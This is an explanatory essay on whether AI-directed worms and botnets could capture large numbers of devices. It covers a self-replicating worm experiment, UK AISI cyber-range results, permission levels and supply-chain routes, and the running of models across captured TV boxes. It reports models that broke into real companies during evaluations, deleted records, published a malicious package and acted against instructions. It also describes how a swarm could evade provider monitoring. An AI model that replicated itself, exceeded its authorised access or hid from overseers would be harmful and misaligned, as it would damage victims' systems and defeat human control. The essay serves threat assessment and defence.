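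Hacking skill does less to increase the share of devices an attacker can reach, because an exploit can't affect a camera if the router drops the message carrying it. AI can help by writing more convincing phishing messages or by using each captured machine to attack its neighbours, but the attacker then has to capture the first machine in every home and office separately. As long as only a tenth of devices are reachable, the attacker can capture at most a tenth. To hold half of all devices, the three shares would have to multiply to one half, or about 79 per cent at each filter if the shares were equal. An attacker who broke into a software supplier could bypass the filters on its customers' machines if the supplier had the necessary permissions.

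### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested how far an adaptive attacker could get. They built a worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single high-end graphics processor, without training it further. They released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and IoT devices. The machines ran several versions of Linux and three generations of Windows Server. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, and others were typical administrator mistakes, such as default passwords and careless settings.

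The worm started on one machine with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses. It had to discover the other machines, find each one's weaknesses, break in, gain administrator-level access and start a copy of itself there, which then did the same. Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without human help. They checked the results by inspecting the machines directly, because the worm could alter its own code, so its logs were not reliable evidence.

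On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level access on 23.1 of the 33 machines (70 per cent) and copied itself to 20.4 (62 per cent). Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations, and for seven generations in two of the runs. The paper's introduction gives the exploited share of the network as 73.8 per cent, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found.

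The worm spread even though it gained administrator-level access in only 44 per cent of its break-in attempts. It identified the right weakness in 82 per cent of attempts, and in two thirds of the failed break-ins the model chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code to carry it out. The worm made up for these failures through repeated attempts, since a machine that resisted one copy would later be attacked by another. If each attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, three attempts would give an 82 per cent chance of at least one success, and five would give 94 per cent. About ten machines were never breached during the week, which suggests that the attempts were not independent and that some systems were too hard for this model.

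With each machine weighted equally, the worm succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on published flaws and 55 per cent of attempts on more general mistakes, such as badly chosen settings. The general mistakes matter more for defence because software updates do not correct them. The success rate was 72 per cent for raising privileges on Linux-type systems, but between 34 and 49 per cent for web applications, Windows privileges and stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues attribute part of this difference to what models learn from, since Linux dominates the exercises used to develop hacking agents. Differences between systems still slowed this worm, but they no longer set a fixed limit on its spread.

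Three further machines had flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them, or 61 per cent. The researchers gave it access to public information about the flaws rather than leaving it to discover them. For two of the three, this information was a document with published instructions. The test shows that a fairly small model can use new information without retraining, so a worm can keep adding methods of attack after its release.

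### What the experiment left out

Guan and colleagues planted a weakness on every machine, let every machine reach every other, and ran no antivirus, intrusion detection or active firewall. Their experiment therefore set the first two filters in the sum to 100 per cent and mainly measured the third. Replacing the invented 50 per cent for the third filter with their 70 per cent raises the total from 50 million devices to 70 million. It doesn't change the shares of devices that are reachable or have a weakness, which keep the total small. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find scattered targets in a mostly well-defended network.

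The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network, sixteen machines at about three a day, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Growth was roughly linear at first, and at that pace the worm would never reach the size of Mirai. Growth might accelerate in a larger network, where more copies could work at once, but a test with 33 machines is too small to show whether it would. The measured pace may also be optimistic, since the researchers supplied the model's computing power from a shared pool in the main runs.

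The researchers also did much of the work themselves. The model could not reliably install copies of itself, so they wrote tools that let it do so on 88 per cent of the machines it had broken into. They also divided each attack into stages and made the model drop approaches that kept failing. A stronger model might need less of this help. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Guan and colleagues withheld the tools, much of the design and other operational details to avoid helping criminals, though they plan to give vetted researchers access. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

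The worm in the experiment was also built without any feature to hide it. Its activity produced regular patterns that ordinary network monitoring could check for. In a real attack, the attacker would try to hide such patterns while the company looked for them, so the experiment gives little evidence about which side would win.

### Stronger models and harder networks

UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks, to test whether stronger models can attack better-defended networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview initially failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates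 an industrial control system. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* later reported that the model had succeeded in about 3 of 10 attempts, but marked the figure as provisional.

The builders of these ranges had put in a route for the attacker to find, but UK AISI planted none in Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had a twelfth run cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

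Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. The models had to gain administrative control of the research area. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, attacking a thousand such networks would cost $168,000, if an attacker had the model and every network were as easy to break into.

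This is the best evidence so far that the exploitable share depends on the attacker as well as the device. Experienced defenders had designed the network and knew of no way through it, yet two models found one. The UK test also had a much harder target than Guan and colleagues' deliberately weakened machines. Tests based on real systems provide similar but less dramatic evidence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in one generation, but GPT-6 Astra still failed 140 of the challenges.

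Zero Energy barely tested whether the models could break into many different systems. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker already inside the network would, but without any login details. UK AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version. It had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which a criminal using the public service would have to get round. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to check who is logging in. UK AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software was missing updates from September 2026 onwards.

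Above all, neither Zero Energy nor The Last Ones had a security team or AI system responding to alarms. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but The Last Ones lacked even that. The Decoder noted that the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. A 15-hour run gives a competent security team time to notice the attack and disconnect machines.

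Active defence can make a large difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a 2026 research paper, added AI agents that strengthened the simulated network, watched for intruders and responded to them. Attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the scenario, and in several configurations the defenders stopped every attack.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points are reasonable. Organisations with good monitoring have a defence that UK AISI did not test, while many others lack that monitoring and have networks less well built than Zero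 Energy.

An attacker cannot simply download either Astra model. UK AISI found in its internal tests of 2025 that open-weight models lagged the leading ones by 6 to 10 months. It has since measured smaller gaps, but warns that these don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability. If they do, models with abilities like those seen in Zero Energy could be available for anyone to run before the end of 2027.

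### The race between exploitation and patching

Attacks outside the laboratory already show some of this adaptability. Computertrends describes an intruder in an AWS decoy system that took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, used unfamiliar tools correctly the first time and changed its approach when something failed. AWS was only moderately confident that this was an AI agent acting alone. In November 2026 the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The attackers were using known kinds of weakness. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that the change was in speed, persistence and low cost. Such attacks can reach many old weaknesses that nobody had previously found it worthwhile to try.

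Owners can fix a software flaw by installing the maker's patch, so break-ins depend partly on whether attackers act first. In AWS's decoys, attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Nearly half of the exploits targeted flaws published that year. Guan and colleagues' worm used flaws published shortly before the tests. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, not days, whereas many of WannaCry's victims had gone months without installing the patch.

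Faster patching reduces the share of devices that attackers can exploit at any given time, even if the number of flaws stays the same. Suppose researchers publish 12 serious flaws a year in a device's software. If the owner installs each patch after a month, one flaw is open at any given time, on average. If the owner takes a day, the device is exposed for about 12 days a year, or 3 per cent of the time. However, faster attackers make each remaining day of exposure more dangerous.

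Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave more than 40 large software and infrastructure companies access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. BBC Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. UK AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own cloud platform and fixed several real problems, including a mistake that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

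The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that nobody can keep AI's defensive use while removing its offensive one, because finding a flaw takes the same knowledge whether one means to fix it or exploit it. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought the alarm over Mythos Preview exaggerated, and cited an analysis by the security company Aisle in which small, cheap models did much of the same work. That may be a fair criticism of Anthropic's marketing, but it would also make a botnet more feasible, since it would mean that attackers don't need the best models to find flaws.

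Defenders have an advantage of scale because a software maker can fix a flaw once and protect every customer who installs the patch, while an attacker has to break into each customer separately. Whether this advantage lasts depends on how good the patches are and how many people install them. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told BBC Science Focus that code written by AI is often convoluted, and that using it to patch existing software could create more vulnerabilities. Even a good patch can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to find where the flaw was.

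### Devices that nobody can patch

A device that gets no patches benefits little from this contest, because an AI that finds more of its flaws helps only the attacker. The maker of a cheap camera or TV box may have provided no means of updating it, may have stopped writing updates after a year or two, or may no longer exist. Many owners would not know that an update was available, and a device with no screen can't easily display a notice. In the example with 12 flaws a year, such a device has 12 open flaws after one year and 24 after two.

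Old equipment causes the same trouble in industry. Sam Thornton, chief operating officer of the security company Bridewell, told ITPro that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls. The NCSC says that much of this equipment, in energy for instance, was never meant to be connected to the internet. Haigh advises taking old systems offline if their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor them properly. A factory can do that at some cost, but a household is unlikely to throw away a working TV box because of a flaw that has no visible effect.

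Even if a device gets no patches, a router or an internet provider can still block the traffic that an attacker needs. But defenders' use of AI will mostly protect browsers, phones, cloud services and other software that its makers still maintain. Cheap devices with very little memory or computing power will remain the easiest to capture in large numbers.

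## What permissions turn access to a machine into control of it?

An intruder starts with the permissions of the program or account they got in through. These may cover one person's files or every computer in a company. A botnet of TV boxes can therefore grow very large without gaining control of the networks it uses, while a single administrator's account may give access to more machines than the Mirai botnet infected.

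### Four levels of control

At the lowest level, the intruder runs a program as an ordinary user. Without administrator rights, the program can read and change that user's files, send traffic and, if the hardware is powerful enough, run an AI model. That is enough to help flood a target with traffic or steal one person's data. The program normally cannot read other people's files or change the operating system, and the machine's administrator can stop and delete it.

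Some programs have fewer permissions than the person using them. Browsers, for example, run code from websites in a sandbox, which separates it from the rest of the computer. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently published, severe flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. But an attacker who runs code inside V8 still has to escape Chrome's sandbox before controlling the computer, so these results don't by themselves show that Astra could take control of one.

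Administering a whole machine gives much more power. An administrator can install software that starts whenever the machine does, read nearly everything stored there, turn off its protection and change the passwords so the owner can no longer log in. The owner can still unplug the machine, erase it and reinstall its software. If it is a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider, the provider can shut it down without logging in.

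Attackers can also do damage through the controls meant for a device's owner. In autumn 2026, hackers warmed supermarket fridges and freezers in several European countries, spoiling food worth millions of euros. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) blamed internet-connected controllers, outdated software and weak or default passwords, and saw no evidence of AI. The owner of a butcher's shop in Athens found one unit set to 150°C, and a technician took two hours to regain control of the settings. The hackers could change the temperature, but they couldn't stop the shop from switching off the units' Wi-Fi to disconnect them.

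The third level covers an organisation's accounts. Most organisations keep a directory, a system that records every user and computer and what each may do. Whoever administers the directory can create accounts, reset passwords and install software on every computer it covers, so an intruder with that privilege can lock out everyone, including the IT department. The organisation still has its cables, power switches and backups, so it can disconnect everything and rebuild, but it can't use its systems in the meantime.

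Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, took a range of services offline as a precaution after detecting an attempted intrusion on a Thursday night in November 2026. Several were still offline on the Saturday, though payments continued, according to Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but IBTimes UK reported that the government had not named the tools and that his statement was not a forensic finding.

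At the highest level, the intruder controls a provider's or vendor's management system. A software maker's update service can install code on its customers' computers because customers agreed to this in advance. A cloud provider's internal console can start, stop and delete machines belonging to thousands of customers. The provider's engineers can shut the service down and customers can disconnect from it, but only after someone notices the intruder.

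### Who can overrule the intruder

The table compares four targets. In each case, the intruder can have full software privileges while other people still control the power, the wires or the contract.

| Target | What control would need | What the owner can still do | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV box at home | Administrator access to one device, which may have a known flaw or arrive already infected | Unplug it or throw it away; a factory reset may fail if the factory software is infected | The internet provider can block its traffic or suspend the line |
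| Office network | An administrator's account in the company's directory | Disconnect the network, switch off machines, rebuild from backups | The internet provider can cut the connection; a cloud login service can suspend accounts |
| Cloud account | The login of the account's chief administrator, usually including a second proof of identity | Prove ownership to the provider and reclaim the account | The provider can freeze the account and stop every machine in it |
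| Telecoms core (the central equipment that routes calls and data and identifies subscribers) | Administrator accounts on several kinds of specialised equipment, often on a separate management network | Send engineers to the equipment, cut its management links, rebuild it | Neighbouring networks can refuse its traffic; governments can give orders to the operator |

Intruders can hold the upper levels of permission for weeks if nobody notices them. In December 2023, hackers wiped much of the core of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside since at least May and had probably had full access since November. They lost that access because the destruction alerted Kyivstar, whose engineers restored service over the following days.

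The owner of an infected TV box has the simplest remedy of anyone in the table, which is to unplug it, but seldom sees a reason to do so. Unplugging is therefore a strong defence only against an intruder who causes visible harm.

A company that runs a central service can often intervene for all its users at once. Sabin reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, read private messages and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. Such a worm might spread very quickly, but Tencent, which runs WeChat, could suspend the accounts or change its own servers without having to fix each phone individually.

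### Why many small captures do not add up

Internet routing depends on announcements sent by network operators' routers. A neighbouring network accepts these announcements only from routers it has agreed to exchange them with. Home routers and cameras have no such agreements, so ten million captured cameras could fill a network's links with traffic but could not announce a route.

A single network operator can redirect traffic meant for another network, which those cameras cannot do. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and mistakenly announced to the rest of the world that it was the way to reach YouTube. Much of the site's traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours. YouTube sent out competing announcements, and the company that connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet stopped passing on the false ones. Many networks now check announcements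 against signed records of who holds which addresses, so the same mistake would probably spread less widely today.

Similarly, any bot can look up a website's name, but only someone with access to the account that manages the name can change the address that everyone receives. An intruder who controls a home router can send only that household to false addresses. Cloud providers also keep customers' virtual machines separate from one another and from the systems that manage them, so an attacker who captures a thousand customers' machines has no more authority over the provider than those customers had.

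Capturing individual computers can still help an attacker reach these systems, because those computers sometimes contain the passwords of people who administer something larger. In 2024, criminals used passwords that malicious software had stolen from individual computers to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores business data in the cloud. The accounts they entered did not require a second proof of identity. Snowflake and the security company Mandiant told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. Mandiant found no evidence that the criminals had breached Snowflake's own systems.

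A larger botnet of PCs is more likely to yield an administrator's password. Suppose one PC in 100,000 belongs to someone who can administer an important management system. A botnet of a million PCs would then include about ten of them. The attacker would still have to recognise those ten and get past any other protection on the accounts, such as a physical security key. Devices such as TV boxes are the easiest to capture in large numbers, but a million of them would probably yield no such password, because hardly anyone administers a network from a TV box.

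A single stolen administrator's account can give an intruder access to far more machines than a break-in at one device. During a Chinese espionage campaign against American telecoms companies, the intruders took over an account at one company that had access to more than 100,000 routers, according to Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House. A botnet would have to break into that many home routers one by one, and home routers are much less important than a telecoms company's.

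### What one update can reach

In a supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches victims by tampering with something they install or depend on, as NotPetya's makers did with an accounting program. The best-known case involved SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors large organisations' networks. Intruders whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence officers put a backdoor, a hidden means of access, into Orion updates that SolarWinds distributed from March 2020. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one of these updates.

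In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies that the intruders had gone on to compromise, or about 0.6 per cent of the 18,000 organisations with the backdoor on their systems. As far as investigators could tell, nobody had used the backdoor to go further into the others.

Two explanations for the gap are plausible, and AI affects them differently. The first is that skilled people had to study each victim's network and decide what was worth stealing, which limited how many they could handle. AI agents could do much of this work, so a future attacker might exploit a far larger share of 18,000 openings. The second is that the intruders had reason to hold back, since every further intrusion gave someone another chance to notice them. Agents working on thousands of victims at once would give defenders thousands of such chances. The security company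 FireEye exposed the whole operation in December 2020 after investigating a break-in on its own network. On the day of the disclosure, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion systems, and Microsoft and other companies soon took over an internet domain that the backdoor relied on.

The outage of 19 July 2024 shows how fast a management system can act. CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which protects computers against intruders, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious fault crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that morning and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself, but not this kind of update.

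Repairing the machines took much longer than crashing them. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to go to them and remove the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days after the outage, that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its costs at about $500 million.

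In little more than an hour, one accidental update reached nearly as many machines as BADBOX 2.0, the largest botnet in the record, and these were business computers rather than TV boxes. That supports Rahul Madduluri's view that breaking into a few widely used suppliers would be enough to cause worldwide harm. It is weaker evidence for a persistent botnet, because the update left the machines unusable. An intruder who wanted to keep them would have had to send software that worked, passed as genuine and attracted no attention. The owners also regained their machines because they could physically reach them, as they could after a deliberate attack.

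Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. To control most of the world's computers and phones this way, an attacker would need the update systems of companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, each of which serves more than a billion devices. These companies sign their updates with secret keys, and devices check the signature before installing anything. The companies also usually release an update to a small group of customers first, which CrowdStrike began doing for this type of update after the outage. Engineers might then notice something wrong with an attacker's update in the first group before it reached the rest.

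### How much authority AI agents have gained

AI agents have broken into several real organisations, and the best-documented cases come from Anthropic. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour by its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, dating from January. In all four, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the public versions.

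Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained logins for the company's applications and infrastructure and accessed several hundred rows of live data in a database. According to Anthropic's later account, the model also deleted records.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application. It stopped after identifying the system as a real cloud account unconnected with the exercise. It may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied that incident less closely than the others and tentatively considers it no worse.

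Claude Mythos 5 came closest to a supply-chain attack with real victims. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code. Mythos 5 used login details from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure, including a database.

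Anyone can open an account on PyPI, so the model needed no special authority over the registry to run code on other people's machines. It never controlled PyPI, whose security systems automatically removed the package. Almost nobody had a reason to install an unknown package, so it reached only fifteen systems. By contrast, 18,000 customers installed the SolarWinds update because they already used and trusted Orion.

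In Anthropic's summaries of the four incidents, no model gained control of an organisation's whole directory or a provider's management system. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and each worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours. They were trying to solve an assigned puzzle and had no instruction to keep their access or take over as much as possible, so the incidents probably understate what the same models could do with that aim. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

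Mythos 5 also tried a supply-chain attack during tests at UK AISI in late July. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test attempts. In the most serious case, the model opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project, but the attempt failed. In later UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra, with its hacking safeguards switched off, completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These percentages depend on both how often each model attempted an attack and how often it succeeded against simulated targets, so they don't measure its chance of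 success against a real software project.

Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, which is evidence that agents can gain authority over a whole organisation. According to Help Net Security, their goal was to recover the stored password data of the chief administrator account for the research area's directory. This goes further than the worm that Guan and colleagues built, which gained administrator-level access to one machine at a time. However, UK AISI calls the goal narrow. The models did not have to use the account, lock anyone out or keep their access once the company's staff knew about them.

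Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. That seems a fair reading of Zero Energy, but it doesn't follow that the models could break into the companies that run update services and cloud platforms. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, Elite, when Irregular tested it on current commercial software and hardware.

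The SolarWinds attack also took months. The intruders were inside the company by September 2019, tested their ability to alter its software that autumn and distributed the first tainted update in March 2020. Agents might work much faster, but they would still have to stay unnoticed inside a software company until its next release, and the longest run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about a day and a half.

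## Where would the AI run, and could captured devices carry it?

A conventional bot costs its operator almost nothing to keep, because the captured device's owner pays for its electricity and internet connection. The operator of an AI-directed botnet also has to buy or steal computing power for its model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute raised this as an objection to Amodei's scenario. Sabin reports Lee's argument that the provider of a commercial model can watch for abuse and cut it off, while attackers who use an open-weight model avoid the provider but still have to pay for computing power.

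The worm that Guan and colleagues built made hundreds of calls to its model for each target. If an agent makes 500 calls per target and the model writes 1,000 tokens each time, that is 500,000 tokens per target. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, this would cost $5 per target, or $5 million for a million targets, not counting the text the model has to read. Mirai only tried a short list of passwords on each device, which cost its operators practically nothing.

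The cost falls if the agent has to work out each kind of device only once. After the agent finds a way into one camera, an ordinary program could repeat the method on identical cameras. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes such a hybrid, in which conventional code does the routine work and the AI steps in when something unexpected happens. Working out a hundred kinds of device would then take 50 million tokens, or $500 at the same price. Lee's objection is therefore weak against a botnet of mass-produced gadgets, but much stronger against a swarm that has to keep working inside thousands of different company networks, where little of what it learns in one applies to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against a single simulated company, Zero Energy, cost $168.

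### A provider's service or a rented server

A provider's service offers the best models at full speed. The captured machine only has to relay messages, so even a cheap camera could serve as an agent's foothold. But the provider receives every request and can close the account, as Anthropic did in the Chinese state-backed campaign of 2025.

An API-based replicator might avoid the cost by stealing login details for commercial AI services, leaving the account owners to pay. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes this possibility. Human criminals already do this. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described one such case, which it estimated could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Few customers would overlook a bill of that size for long, and the provider can cancel the stolen login and search for other accounts that send similar requests,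 so a swarm that relied on stolen accounts would need a steady supply of new ones.

With an open-weight model on a rented server, no AI company sees the requests. Chris Canal, who runs the AI-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that nobody has a robust way to build safeguards into an open-weight model that would stop it from acting as a worm. In work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, EquiStamp found that practically any published method of removing a model's safeguards works. That leaves the company that owns the server, which can shut it down if it learns what the server is doing or stops receiving rent.

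Successful criminals could afford to rent the chips. If a powerful data-centre chip costs $3 an hour, 40 of them cost about $2,900 a day, and the alleged operator of 911 S5 received about $99 million. A swarm without human backers would have to find its own income. TechRadar reports Anthropic's suggestion that an AI worm could sell its services on a freelancing site, and Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the company on "a model that scams people for compute credits". These are conjectures about future systems, but they are plausible because people already make money in both ways. An agent would have to do so without a legal identity and continue after customers or victims complained.

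### Fifteen TV boxes and one model

Captured devices have no provider or landlord, and their owners seldom check what the devices are doing. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) examined whether such devices could run the AI as well as carry out its commands. This study, for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, drew the replies about "vendor exaggeration" in October. According to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, the study divided replication into five steps: finding a target, gaining the right to run code on it, transferring the model's weights and supporting software, running the model there, and starting again from the new machine. Different experiments covered different steps.

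One experiment measured how fast cheap hardware could run a fairly capable model. The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and used them to run Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters. Each box had 4 gigabytes (GB) of memory according to Tom's Hardware, which considers that generous for such devices, or 1 to 4 GB according to Centrum.cz. The model can't fit on one box, because its weights fill 13 GB even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter. The researchers therefore split it into parts, called shards, and each box did its share of the calculation for every token.

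Together the 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly one word fragment every two and a half seconds. That is about 33,700 tokens a day, so the 500,000-token task in the example above would take about 15 days. The speed also depends on Gemma using only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need more than six times as much arithmetic per token.

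A larger botnet would run more copies of the model, but each copy would be just as slow. A million boxes would make about 67,000 groups of 15, with a combined output of 26,000 tokens a second. They could finish about 4,500 of the 500,000-token tasks a day, though each task would take 15 days. That may be tolerable for an agent studying a TV box that nobody will ever update, but it is far too slow for attacking a company whose staff change the passwords in an afternoon.

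A botnet would probably run more slowly than the measured speed. Tom's Hardware notes that the test boxes benefited from being on the same local network, whereas captured boxes would mostly be in different homes. If each token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn, and each transfer over the internet added a tenth of a second, the extra 1.5 seconds per token would reduce the speed to about 0.25 tokens per second. Some ways of splitting a model require many more exchanges per token and would slow it far more.

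Larger models make the delay worse. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in the study, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than 1 terabyte (1,000 GB). Holding that much would take more than 250 boxes with 4 GB of memory each, and in practice even more, because each box needs some memory for its own software.

| Where the model runs | Tokens per second | Time for 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
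| 15 TV boxes on one local network (measured speed) | 0.39 | 15 days |
| 15 TV boxes in different homes (assumed delay of 0.1 seconds per transfer) | 0.25 | 23 days |
| 250 TV boxes holding a 1 TB model (same delay; calculation time ignored) | 0.04 | 145 days |
| One powerful computer or a provider's service (assumed speed) | 50 | Under 3 hours |

A group of boxes also has to keep running until its task is finished. If each box has a 1 per cent chance per day of being restarted, unplugged or cleaned, only about one group in ten will get through 15 days without losing a box. A spare could take over, but it would first need the part of the weights that the lost box held.

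Anthropic applied its measurement to a fleet the size of Kimwolf, one of the largest botnets ever found, with about two million devices. Tom's Hardware reports that such a fleet could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output roughly equal to that of 40 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips of a previous generation. By that estimate, one H100 matches the output of 50,000 TV boxes. Tom's Hardware calls the comparison messy, and different devices and models would change it. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the fleet would have only the inference capacity of a modest computer room.

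### Setting up the next copy

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman report that it succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. That ability would let an AI worm cross from one kind of device to another. However, most of the types Tom's Hardware names are much more powerful than a TV box. They include Apple's Macs, Xeon servers, a PC with a high-end gaming card, and data-centre chips from Google and AMD. Of the types named, only Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small board for robots and cameras, is close in power to the cheap devices in the study's headline claim.

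The model also improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that its success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. Centrum.cz gives the final figure as 61 to 84 per cent, so the gain may have been as small as 16 percentage points. The copies all had the same weights and learned only from the notes. A swarm could pass on such notes in a file of a few pages, which even a slow connection can carry.

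Speed is again the obstacle on cheap hardware. Anthropic estimated from the number of tokens the models needed for this step and the speed of the TV boxes that the set-up would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma's range is about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, which suggests that 500,000 tokens for a whole attack is a reasonable guess. Tom's Hardware notes that conventional malware can finish within seconds if the target is what its makers expected, and calculates that preparing two million devices would take some 6,300 years of one agent's time, even at the fastest rate.

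The second comparison overstates the difficulty, because the copies would share the work and their number would grow. Suppose one group of 15 boxes takes ten days to establish another group. After 17 doublings, or 170 days, there would be about 131,000 groups with almost two million boxes. This assumes that no group is lost and that reachable, vulnerable boxes never run short. If restarts and cleaning broke up half of the groups every ten days, the number would not grow. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic likewise said that a slow network could keep growing if its devices infected enough additional machines. A slow botnet could therefore still become large, but one that doubles every ten days gives its opponents far more time to respond than Slammer did.

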